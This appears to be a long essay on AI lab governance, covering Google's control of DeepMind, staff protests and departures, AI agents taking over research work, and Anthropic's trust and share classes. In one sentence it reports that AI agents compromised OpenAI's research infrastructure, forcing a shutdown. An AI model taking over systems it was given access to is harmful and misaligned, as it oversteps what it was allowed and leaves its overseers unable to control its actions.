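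Google never said who sat on the ethics board. In *DeepMind and Google* (2019), the journalist Hal Hodson reported that a secret agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The agreement resembled OpenAI's AGI clause, but OpenAI was a separate company that could have sued Microsoft. Google owned DeepMind, and it is unclear who could have sued Google on the board's behalf.

After the sale, DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a structure that Google could not override. They hoped to become a more separate company within Alphabet, the parent that Google created in 2015. The Wall Street Journal's Parmy Olson reported that they described a plan to become a "global interest company" at a 2017 staff retreat in Scotland. According to The Verge Today's summary of Olson's article, one of their proposals was to take the legal form of a nonprofit, because they believed no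 single company should control such powerful AI.

Google ended the talks in April 2021. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options had included a partial spin-out, and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. The board could catch mistakes, but it could hardly protect DeepMind from a decision Google's executives wanted.

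DeepMind depended on Google for money as well as machines. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google wrote off £1.1 billion in loans to the lab that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed either Google's continued support or another investor willing to pay for years of research, but Google owned most of what such an investor would have wanted to buy.

### Why Google refused

In the earlier example, the owner of both the weights and the chips got 90 of the 120, and the research team got 30. If Google had given DeepMind the weights and code but kept the chips, neither could have produced anything without the other, and each would have received 60. On these numbers, Google should have refused unless someone paid it 30 or independence made the team productive enough to raise the total to 180. DeepMind had no money of its own, and an increase that large was implausible.

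However, DeepMind's founders wanted control more than profit, and a contract could have given Google the profits while letting an outside board decide how anyone used the technology. Google would then have paid for research that the board might forbid it to use. Under the theory, an owner could accept this if the researchers would otherwise leave together. DeepMind's staff never seem to have threatened to do so, and no company publicly offered to hire them all, whereas Microsoft later offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff.

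Google's refusal is still weak evidence for the theory, because most other explanations predict it too. Alphabet's directors would have struggled to justify giving shareholders' property to a body that might never return anything. Google may also have decided that it needed DeepMind's work in its own products. OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, had released its language model GPT-3 the year before, and putting DeepMind's research to commercial use was starting to look urgent.

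DeepMind's leaders instead gained power within Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined group. Hassabis now led the work on Google's most important models, which gave him more real authority over Google's AI than a small independent lab would have had. But Google could take this authority back without anyone's consent.

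In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Hassabis described the change as his own decision. Several engineers told Nolan they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (Nolan, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google replied that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Either side may turn out to be right, since that autonomy now depends on what Google's executives allow.

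### What staff protests at Google have changed

Google's employees won their clearest victory in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

Staff had persuaded Google to adopt the policy, but Google kept the right to change it and removed those two promises in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

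Later protests achieved less. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter calling for an end to military contracts, but Google did not end them. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for nearly any purpose, including autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*. DeepMind's founders had sold the company on the understanding that Google would not allow such military use. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned when he failed.

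The size of the contracts explains some of the difference. Maven was reportedly worth at most $15 million initially, so Google gave up little by dropping it, while later contracts were larger and brought Google closer to an important customer. The protesters were also a small minority, whereas 97% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter of November 2023. A threat to leave for another lab is also weaker if that lab does military work too. OpenAI had made its own agreement with the Pentagon, though Anthropic had refused the terms on offer.

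Google's managers may have changed their minds about military work. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and competition with China had made it more acceptable to many people in the industry, perhaps including some who would have signed the letter in 2018. If so, the protests failed partly because fewer colleagues agreed with them, which is hard to distinguish from employees losing bargaining power.

The staff have affected what Google can build more than what it permits. Nolan reports that in one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Google had brought Shazeer back from Character.AI less than two years earlier. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed three release dates, and some Google employees told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Nolan's sources also mention offers from richer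 rivals and the hope of owning shares before those rivals went public. Many of the departures therefore had nothing to do with protest.

Outside offers like these let researchers demand more pay, but they don't transfer any of Google's rights. In the example, Google could earn 60 without the team. If a rival offered the team 50, and Google and the team split the remaining gain of 10 equally, the team would receive 55 instead of 30. Google would still own the weights and chips and could sell the model to the military.

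Researchers who want a legal say in how a company uses their work therefore have to start their own company. Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with several senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. According to Axios, he told The New York Times that it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests." Google will be an investor and a cloud provider, so Discovery Loop starts in much the same position as OpenAI did with Microsoft in 2019. Its independence will depend heavily on whether Google also has a licence to its models or the right to be its only cloud provider.

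## What changes when AI does the researchers' work

Jeff Dean and his colleagues could found Discovery Loop because they took their skill with them when they left Google. A lab can own a model that does some of the same work, though it can't own the researchers' skill. Frontier labs now give a growing share of their research to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it and fixing what fails. The lab owns the weights that give an agent its ability, but it rents most of the compute the agent runs on.

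### Skill that a lab can own

A lab can deny researchers access to a model, though not to their own knowledge, and Hart and Moore equate this power to exclude with ownership. The lab can also run as many copies of the model as it has chips for, and unlike researchers, the copies cannot resign. If a lab's models can help produce their successors, researchers' threats to quit are weaker, which also benefits investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the company's business plan.

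Long-serving researchers have been hard to replace partly because of what they know, such as how to fix research systems when they break. Agents already do some of this work, and in OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, staff say that agents excel at it. Several teams held regular sessions to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

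### What the agents can do so far

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents finish, without human help, the tasks that researchers give them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

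METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers a computer can check, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

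Models have also done poorly at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the published technique, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one invention, and both labs have since released stronger models. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the technique, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention.

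Other tests suggest that AI still falls short mainly in judgement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two cases in which agents did all the engineering on an unpublished research question, but the original researchers rejected both results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

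Researchers may not keep this advantage for long. The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI's staff discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers' edge in ideas would last.

### Whether agents multiply researchers or replace them

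Anthropic let METR study its internal data to measure how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the reasoning.

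In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates what this implies for research labour. Cotra reasons that models improve through better methods as well as more training compute, so if overall progress has doubled without extra growth in compute, methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Better methods require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, twelve.

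Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a lab with faster researchers would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

progress = (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

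In the formula, the value of an extra researcher depends on whether agents need people to direct them. Suppose agents raise research labour tenfold and compute stays the same. Progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55), and an extra chip is worth about 3.5 times as much as before. If agents need direction, and each new researcher directs as many agents as each existing researcher does, an extra researcher is also worth about 3.5 times as much. If agents work without direction, an extra researcher adds one unit of labour to a total that is already ten times as large, and is worth only about a third as much as before.

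Compute gains value either way, and labs seem to find new uses for it quickly. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, compute use by Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week in the workloads it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

### Spending on staff and on compute

Labs already spend more on compute than on researchers. In 2025, $10.6 billion of OpenAI's research and development costs went to Microsoft, probably mostly for compute. That left at most $8.6 billion for researchers' pay and everything else. Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026.

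Agents are shifting the balance further from people to compute. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used about $600 worth of agents a day at list prices. By October the figure was $2,400, or $576,000 over a year of 240 working days. If use has kept growing at the rate Emberson estimates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the median researcher's agents now cost more per year than OpenAI's average stock pay, which was about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen, or about $5.5 million a year.

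List prices probably overstate what OpenAI pays to run its own models. But when chips are scarce, those prices give a rough idea of the sales OpenAI loses by using chips for research.

OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. This measures how valuable agents are to a team that still has most of its people, but not what the agents could do if everybody left, which is what matters in a dispute with the staff.

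### The three-party example with agents

In the original example, the legal owner (O) and the compute supplier (C) could produce 60 without the research team (T), while T and C could produce 90 without O. Suppose AI agents now do most of the research. O and C can produce 110 without T because the agents keep working. T and C can produce only 40 without O because the team no longer has the models that did much of its work. All three together still produce 120.

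The Shapley value now gives O 45, T 10 and C 65. T gets a third of what O and C would lose without T, plus a sixth of what T and C could produce without O. T's share was 60/3 + 90/6 = 35 and is now 10/3 + 40/6 = 10. O gains the 25 that T loses. C's share doesn't change, because C can produce 50 more with O than before and 50 less with T.

### A weaker check on executives and boards

If agents can do the researchers' work, a threat of mass resignation puts much less pressure on directors. In the earlier example, directors gave up a safety halt they valued at 30 because they saw a 70% chance of a mass departure, which would do damage they valued at 50. If agents reduce that damage to 10, the directors order the halt even if they are certain everyone will leave.

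Executives also depend less on the researchers. Researchers who think a model is dangerous can delay it by refusing to work on it, unless AI agents could finish the training run without them. The effect on safety therefore depends on whether the staff or the people giving the orders are more cautious. In either case, the board's formal right to overrule the executives matters more, because the staff can do less to restrain them.

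A board may also find it harder to learn what is happening. In 2023, OpenAI's directors relied on screenshots from a senior manager, and a lab with fewer researchers has fewer people who could warn its directors or the public. Directors could use AI agents to study the evidence themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that raised its chance of understanding its options from 20% to 50% would get its favourite project 50% of the time instead of 20%. But executives normally decide which agents run and what data those agents can see.

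The staff could regain their power during a halt if the dangerous model also does the research. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with heavy restrictions. If a board stopped all internal use of a model, it would lose the agents doing its research, possibly while facing a staff revolt. Without the team, O and C might then produce something closer to 60 than 110, unless older models could take over most of the work.

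### How some researchers could become more powerful

Agents could instead increase the power of the few people who know how to direct them. If a lab has let its other researchers go, it may have nobody else who can choose promising experiments or notice that an agent's result is wrong. OpenAI's September report suggests that people still do most of this work. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and in the previous six months, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

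Departing researchers would also keep more of their power if they could rent equally good models elsewhere. The table gives the shares under different assumptions.

| | O and C without T | T and C without O | O's share | T's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 90 | 20 | 35 | 65 |
| Agents replace the team | 110 | 40 | 45 | 10 | 65 |
| Agents need a few people (T) to direct them | 30 | 40 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 51.7 |
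| Agents replace the team, but leavers can rent equally good ones | 110 | 110 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 76.7 |
| Agents need a few people, who can rent equally good ones | 30 | 110 | 8.3 | 48.3 | 63.3 |

If T is ten people instead of a thousand, a share of 36.7 gives each of them far more than a researcher got in the original example. Ten people can also more easily agree to leave together, and a competitor can afford to hire them all. At the $250 million that Meta reportedly offered one researcher, they would cost $2.5 billion, a tenth of what Microsoft expected to pay for OpenAI's whole staff in 2023. The supplier does best when the owner and the team can manage without each other, since each still needs chips.

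Few outsiders can rent models as good as the ones the labs use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, who points out that labs keep stronger models for internal use and run them with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public. Researchers who left to found a start-up would lose access to both the models and the compute. Those who moved to another frontier lab would lose much less, and so might OpenAI staff who joined Microsoft, if its licence covers the models OpenAI uses for research. AI agents should therefore make it harder to found a rival lab but have less effect on moves between existing ones.

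### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

| What to measure | If agents are replacing researchers | If a few people are becoming harder to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Work that agents finish unaided | They choose research directions and judge results well | They do well only at building and running experiments |
| Pay | The best researchers' pay falls relative to spending on compute | Offers to a few people rise while most researchers' pay stagnates |
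| Progress after key people leave | New models arrive on schedule | The next model comes late or disappoints |

Measuring the gap between internal and rentable models as well would show how much leavers lose.

Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current models automate it, could help with the first of these measurements. OpenAI has already sorted what its agents write into the list's six categories, which run from deciding what to work on to communicating results. But averaging the ratings would be misleading, because agents that did 95% of the work could still be useless without the people who did the rest. Retention figures have a similar weakness, because they count everyone equally.

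To test directly whether agents make even leading researchers easier to replace, a lab could let agents run a research programme for three months without its usual leaders and compare the results with those of a similar team. Departures provide a rougher test. Google's delays with Gemini in the year it lost Noam Shazeer and John Jumper are hard to interpret, because low morale may also have slowed the work. If labs later lose people of similar standing and still release models on time, that would suggest that agents do make such people easier to replace.

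On current evidence, agents have replaced a good deal of engineering labour but few of the people who decide what to try. The figures of 110 and 40 therefore describe a lab that may exist soon but does not yet. METR's time horizon is doubling every few months, so a year-old measurement will be a poor guide to how much leverage staff have when they threaten to resign.

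## Who elects Anthropic's board: the trust, the founders and the employees

If AI agents weaken the staff's threat to resign, more will depend on who chooses a lab's directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, in which the founders have a majority. Employees can sometimes decide whether one of the trust's four directors takes office or keeps the seat.

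### Five classes of shares

This arrangement took its present form when Anthropic listed in November 2026. The company describes five classes of shares on the cover of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, employees and many investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
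| T | The trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly suppliers and other business partners | Nothing, with narrow legal exceptions | Yes |

Only Class A shares are for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The founders would win a general vote even if every Class A holder voted against them.

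Technology founders often keep control like this. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, notes that Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. His votes decide Meta's whole board, but the votes of Anthropic's founders decide only three seats. The New York Times Company, another of Lichtenberg's comparisons, is a closer match for the trust, because a family trust holds most of a class of shares that elects about 70% of the company's directors.

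In August 2026 Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve special Class F shares for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. In its filing, Anthropic called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters reprint). A majority of the founders decides how to cast the Class F votes, so four of the seven can choose three directors. If there is no majority, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' Class A votes, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. For example, if the Class A votes split 60 to 40, the Class F votes do too, and the ordinary shareholders decide the outcome.

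Rijo found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities. The founders already have a majority, so those votes make no difference while the founders agree, but they could matter in a deadlock.

In late October, the holders of the three seats that the general vote now fills were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

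The trust's directors made up only half of those in office, and for at least five months the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the listing.

### How the trust works

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, so its trustees manage it to achieve a purpose (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Most trusts instead hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have suitable incentives at "key junctures" where its decisions would affect people far beyond the company.

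The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil Shah, a global health specialist, is the chair. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

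Zinner reports that existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. The notice gives the committee a chance to object to a candidate, but Zinner mentions no power to reject one. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals.

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so a halt that halved the share price would cost them nothing, while the founders would lose a great deal. Weinberg reports that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is enough to make a trustee want to keep the position. But the other trustees decide who stays, so managers and investors can't threaten to remove a trustee.

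The trustees can't order Anthropic to do anything. They elect directors, who owe their duties to the company and can ignore the trustees' advice. If the trustees are disappointed with a director, they have to find a replacement, which could take too long in an emergency.

The pre-listing charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. By contrast, loops interprets the notice as a warning that gives the trust time to act through its directors.

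The trustees also wouldn't learn from notice of a transfer that a model had behaved badly in testing. They are probably even less well informed than the board, though according to Weinberg's source they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety there, so they do learn some of what the board knows. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its membership supports that view, since none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Yet Anthropic's prospectus lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the company wants trustees to have.

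### The seat that employees can decide

The trust can fill three of its four seats as it likes. The fourth belongs to a "designated" director, and 凤凰网 describes an additional check on it:

1. The trust names a new designated director, or decides to remove the present one without alleging misconduct.
2. The board's nominating committee approves the decision or refuses it.
3. If the committee refuses, it refers the decision to a vote of the company's employees.
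4. The decision takes effect if the employees support it and fails if they don't.

The co-founders receive no Class E shares, the class Anthropic created for employees, but one of them, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company." Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report). The trust's power over the board therefore makes it legal for a founder to sit on the committee that challenges the trust.

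Founders and employees can use the check only to reject a decision by the trust to change who holds the seat. They can't use it to remove a designated director who votes against them or to put forward their own candidate.

Even so, the check greatly affects who can be sure of a majority. The trust is sure of three seats, the founders are sure of three while they agree, and the seventh may depend on the employees. In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik adapted the Shapley value to voting. Their index measures a party's power by how often it supplies the deciding votes across every order in which the parties could join a coalition. If the trust freely controlled four seats, it would be decisive in every order and the founders in none. If the employees fully controlled the seventh seat, any two of the three parties would have a majority. Whoever joined second would then be decisive, so each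 party would have an index of one-third.

The second calculation overstates the employees' power, because they vote only if the committee refuses, and even then they can't choose the director. It also treats all alliances as equally likely. The founders run the company and hired many of its staff, so an alliance between founders and employees seems more likely than one between employees and the trust.

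### Votes for people who could leave

Founders and employees could damage Anthropic by leaving, and both have some influence over who sits on the board. Large suppliers could damage it too, but they hold non-voting shares and have to rely on their contracts. The theory gives this division some support, because a take-or-pay contract already protects a supplier's investment, but no contract can fully protect the effort a researcher puts into learning one lab's systems. A researcher may be more willing to make that effort with some assurance that a new board won't discard the work, though one contested seat provides only a little.

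This reasoning doesn't cover the trustees, whose votes are meant to protect people outside the bargain.

An employee vote could also replace a revolt. OpenAI's staff had no vote in November 2023, so they threatened to leave. Anthropic's staff could reject a director and stay in their jobs, and the trustees would learn how much support they had among the staff before giving an order that might wreck the company. But employees would also learn from the result how many colleagues agreed with them, as OpenAI's staff did from their letter. If 90% of the staff voted against the trust, it would become easier to organise a mass resignation.

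Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but many of the people who vote them also own ordinary shares. An employee with ordinary shares would have the same financial reason to reject a cautious director as OpenAI's staff had to bring Altman back. The vote could therefore contribute to what the Harvard Law Review chapter calls amoral drift, in which profit gradually overrides a company's mission.

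### A halt that the founders oppose

Suppose the directors elected by the trust want to withdraw a profitable model for six months, and the three elected by the founders want to keep selling it. Both sides could claim to be following the company's purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes very similar promises to humanity from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the wording of such a promise is unlikely to settle the dispute, and the outcome would depend on how many directors voted each way.

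The table assumes that every seat is filled at the start, that the founders' directors vote together, and that the nominating committee rejects every change the trust makes to the designated seat.

| What happens | For the halt | Against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designated director supports the halt | 4 | 3 | Halt |
| The designated director opposes it, and employees block the trust from removing them | 3 | 4 | No halt |
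| Employees allow the removal but reject the successor | 3 | 3 | No halt |
| Employees allow both the removal and the successor | 4 | 3 | Halt |

A tied motion fails under ordinary board rules, and if the chief executive can still break ties, he would vote against the halt. An empty seat therefore helps whoever wants to carry on as before, which would usually be the executives.

The trustees have good reason to fill a vacancy in the designated seat before a dispute arises. The trust would then have four votes when one came, and nobody else could remove that director before the next election. If the trustees waited, they would have to win over the committee or the employees during the dispute. The founders therefore have good reason to examine the candidate carefully.

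With four votes, the trust's directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. OpenAI's board removed Altman as a director as well as chief executive, but Anthropic's founders could keep electing Amodei to the board, where he could argue and vote against the directors who had dismissed him. Those directors might also need his help, since the board would depend on executives and engineers to carry out the halt. The trust would be in a better position than OpenAI's old board in one respect, because the trustees have no board seats to give up. Even if all four directors resigned under pressure, the trustees could elect four more, subject to the check on the designated director.

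### Founders and employees against the trust

Suppose the trustees decide that Anthropic is developing models too fast and want a more cautious board. Nobody can stop them from replacing three of their directors, but for a majority they also need the designated director, whom the founders and most of the staff support. If the trust tries to remove that director, the committee refuses, and the employees vote to keep them, the trust can rely on only three of the seven directors.

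In this case, the founders and employees can overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus. But they can't install their own director, so the trust can keep looking for someone who shares its concerns and whom the staff will accept. The result might be a reasonable compromise, or it might be a pleasant, well-known person who avoids conflict, since such candidates are the easiest to elect.

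If the designated director sides with the trust instead, the alliance loses the vote, but the founders could still threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them. They did something similar on a much smaller scale when they left OpenAI. A mass departure would be more credible if the founders led it, because they have worked together for years, could raise money quickly and could tell the staff where they would all be going.

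A united staff can therefore defeat the trust either by voting, which covers only one board seat, or by threatening to leave. If AI agents made most researchers easy to replace, that threat would lose much of its force, but the employee vote would count as much as before.

### Whether shareholders can override the trust

Critics doubted for years that the trust had much power. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's description of "failsafe" provisions, which allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The site called the description vague. It then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and learned what majorities such changes required, but said all its concerns remained in some form. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an account of the same charter, is more favorable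 about the clauses protecting the trust's shares and describes them as consistent with a real attempt to make the trust independent.

The objection was still current in June 2026, when Gioino (2026) wrote about a paper by two legal scholars in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

The charter Anthropic adopted that September answers part of the objection. loops found nothing in it that lets other shareholders override the trust. Turning the Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. But the trust agreement and a voting agreement were not public in early October. loops presumed that the trust agreement still let a very large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and thought the voting agreement might bind the trust's choice of directors.

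The prospectus also explains how the trustees choose one another, how long they serve and which of the directors they pick needs further approval. The trustees can choose four directors, but whether someone else can end that power depends on the trust agreement as well as the charter.

The founders' share also changes who could use a failsafe to remove the trust. If a failsafe survives, requires 75% of the general vote and counts the Class F share, the public shareholders couldn't use it by themselves, because they have only 49.9% of the vote. The founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. At a threshold of 85%, they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. These figures would change if the failsafe excluded the Class F share or counted each class separately.

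### Changing the rules and outlasting the founders

Under Delaware law, a company's board must propose a charter amendment before shareholders can approve it. The trust's directors can therefore refuse to propose one if all four are in office and agree, and the founders can defeat one in the general vote. A class of shares also normally votes separately on an amendment that would weaken its own rights, so the trust, the founders and the employees should each be able to protect the special rights of their own class. Class N shares carry no vote except in narrow cases, such as an amendment that would harm that class in particular.

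| Right | What could end or change it |
|---|---|
| The trust elects four directors | The trust's consent with large majorities of other classes, or possibly a clause in the trust agreement |
| The founders cast 50.1% of the general vote | The departure of enough founders |
| Employees vote on the designated director | A charter amendment, which would normally need their approval |
| Suppliers have no general vote | The sale of their shares to an unrelated buyer, which generally gives the buyer ordinary votes |

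KSL reports that the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, once most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share no longer exists. Companies used to adopt this structure to slow down hostile takeovers. If each group includes one of the three directors elected by ordinary shareholders, an outside investor who won every contest would need about two years from the first election to the last to take all three seats. The investor would still face four directors from the trust.

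Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. The trust would no longer face a united bloc of founders on the board, but the company would also lose whatever restraint the founders' commitment to safety had provided. The trustees would have to judge technical risks with the help of managers they might know much less well than the founders.

In a dispute, directors loyal to the trust could also end the founders' voting majority by dismissing enough founders, if a dismissed founder counted as having left. This would be an extreme step, and the resulting revolt might do more damage than the founders' votes had done.

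Anthropic has planned for the loss of the trust's shares as well. According to KSL, if someone with no commitment to the mission gained control of the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the new holder could choose four directors with a very different idea of what benefits the public.

### What legal scholars make of it

*The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), by Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, argues that directors have strong incentives to favour shareholders, because shareholders elect them and directors' pay often depends on shareholders' gains. By that argument, Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation does little on its own, because it lets directors consider safety but gives them no personal reason to do so. The trust deals with part of this problem by changing who elects the directors.

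After Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, Tallarita wrote in the Harvard Business Review that even inventive governance structures would struggle to contain the profit motive. Directors who are independent of investors won't necessarily serve the public well, and a group of trustees that selects its own members may answer to nobody. Anthropic partly addresses this lack of accountability by letting employees reject one director, but employees who own shares aren't a neutral check. Tallarita discussed what would make safety precautions last when they conflicted sharply with profit on a podcast about the prospectus (Frazier 2026, *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*).

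*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026), the paper behind Gioino's article, compares AI labs with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Gioino counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission power over investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which continued the sales. The independent board sued but failed to reverse the deal. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of removing the brand's chief executive, David Stever, over its political activism.

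In Grossman and Hart's terms, Ben & Jerry's board had a list of specific rights, while Unilever, as the owner, had the residual rights to decide most of what the list left out. Anthropic's trust has no such list to argue about, because it elects directors who can use the company's residual rights over its weights, money and future contracts. This makes the trust potentially much stronger than Ben & Jerry's board, but its strength depends on finding four people who will use those rights when the founders and staff would rather they didn't.

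## How a nonprofit controls OpenAI, and who can enforce its purpose

The OpenAI Foundation, like Anthropic's trust, controls a company by choosing its directors. The Foundation appoints all of them, whereas the trust elects four of seven. One of the Foundation's committees can also halt the release of a model directly. But the Foundation owns a large part of the company, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it loses money if a halt lowers the share price.

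### From charity to public benefit corporation

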